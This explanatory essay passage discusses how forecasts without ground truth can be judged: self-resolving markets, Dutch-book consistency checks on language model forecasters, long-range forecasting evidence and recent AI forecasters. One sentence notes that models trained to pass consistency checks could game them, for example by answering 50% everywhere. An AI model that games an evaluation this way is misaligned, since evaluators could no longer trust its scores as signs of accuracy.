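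*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical about ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, and calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. One apparent success was a market on whether scientific results would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and its organisers settled it on the final prices because the repeat studies were taking too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this doesn't show that a market could work without real results. Srinivasan and colleagues' design avoids part of the criticism because it pays nothing to people who all repeat the same number, but they leave practical tests to future work.

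### Consistency checks

Another approach compares a forecaster's answers with one another, so it needs neither an outcome nor other people's opinions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The size of this Dutch book profit measures how inconsistent the probabilities are.

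The calculation assumes an automated market maker whose prices move as the trader buys. In its standard version, a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% allows the trader a sure profit of about one cent, which is enough to fail the check. An error of the same size allows a larger profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%. A forecaster who gives extinction 1% and survival 89% is also ten percentage points off, because her probabilities add up to 90%, but she allows a sure profit of nearly six cents.

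Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 with ten rules of this kind. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all with known outcomes, and compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly. The examples show how each rule would apply to extinction.

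| Rule | Example | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(war) × P(extinction given war) = P(war and extinction) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | Extinction and survival add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | Extinction by 2090 is no likelier than by 2100 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Either–or | "War or plague" is at least as likely as each alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
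| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did very well, perhaps because a forecaster is unlikely to satisfy it by accident. The combined figures are less impressive. Models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link between inconsistency and Brier scores may reflect that better models do better at everything. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. But few models were tested, and all of them are now well out of date.

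Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by adjusting its answers to make them consistent with one another. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. In these models, consistency seems to have accompanied good forecasting without causing it. It could stop being a sign of accuracy if developers trained models to pass the checks, since a model that answers 50% to everything already passes several of them.

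A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. In a desert town where it rains on five days a year, a forecaster might say every morning that rain has a probability of 70%, that a dry day has 30%, and that rain on both of the next two days has 49%. If she treats the days as independent, these answers are consistent. Yet her Brier score over a year is about 0.48, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Weather records would soon reveal her error, but there is no comparable record of outcomes that would reveal an equally large error in a consistent forecast of extinction.

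Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle by 2028. These will help show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years, which is much shorter than a century.

### From short questions to extinction

Extinction estimates would be easier to judge if skill on short-term questions carried over to them, but the evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. Clancy cites a 2023 survey by Rhys about the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Superforecasters and academics made equally accurate best guesses, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect. He also cites a 2014 project led by Gary Ackerman, in which experts forecast attacks with biological weapons from 2013 to 2022. The middle values of their forecasts added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. Clancy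 sees this as a hint that lower estimates are better, but it is weak evidence. If attacks are independent and 2.75 was the right average, there was still a 24% chance of one or none.

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In July 2026, Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best of each were too close to tell apart. In May, general-purpose models still trailed the professional forecasters on Metaculus. But some companies add software that guides a model through a long research process, and Metaculus estimated that this improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the models themselves. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI system came third.

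AI forecasts are also fast and cheap. When Scott Alexander asked one system how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040, it read and cited 212 sources in five minutes for $8. At that speed and price, researchers can ask thousands of linked questions, check the answers for consistency and build a record much faster than they could with human teams.

But Metaculus Cup questions cover events such as the next election in Nepal and resolve within months. On the question about colds, one AI system gave 7%, another gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check the estimates until 2040. AI forecasters often run on similar models and use the same web pages, so they may make the same mistakes, and adding more AI forecasters would not help much.

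Alexander himself rejected the AI forecasters' estimates for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His allies were spending heavily to bring the treaty about, and the two systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are good, and admitted that this looked bad. Anyone who dislikes an AI system's extinction estimate can make the same objection, and more success at forecasting elections wouldn't refute it. The objection has some basis, since superforecasters with excellent records on other questions gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics result it achieved in 2025.
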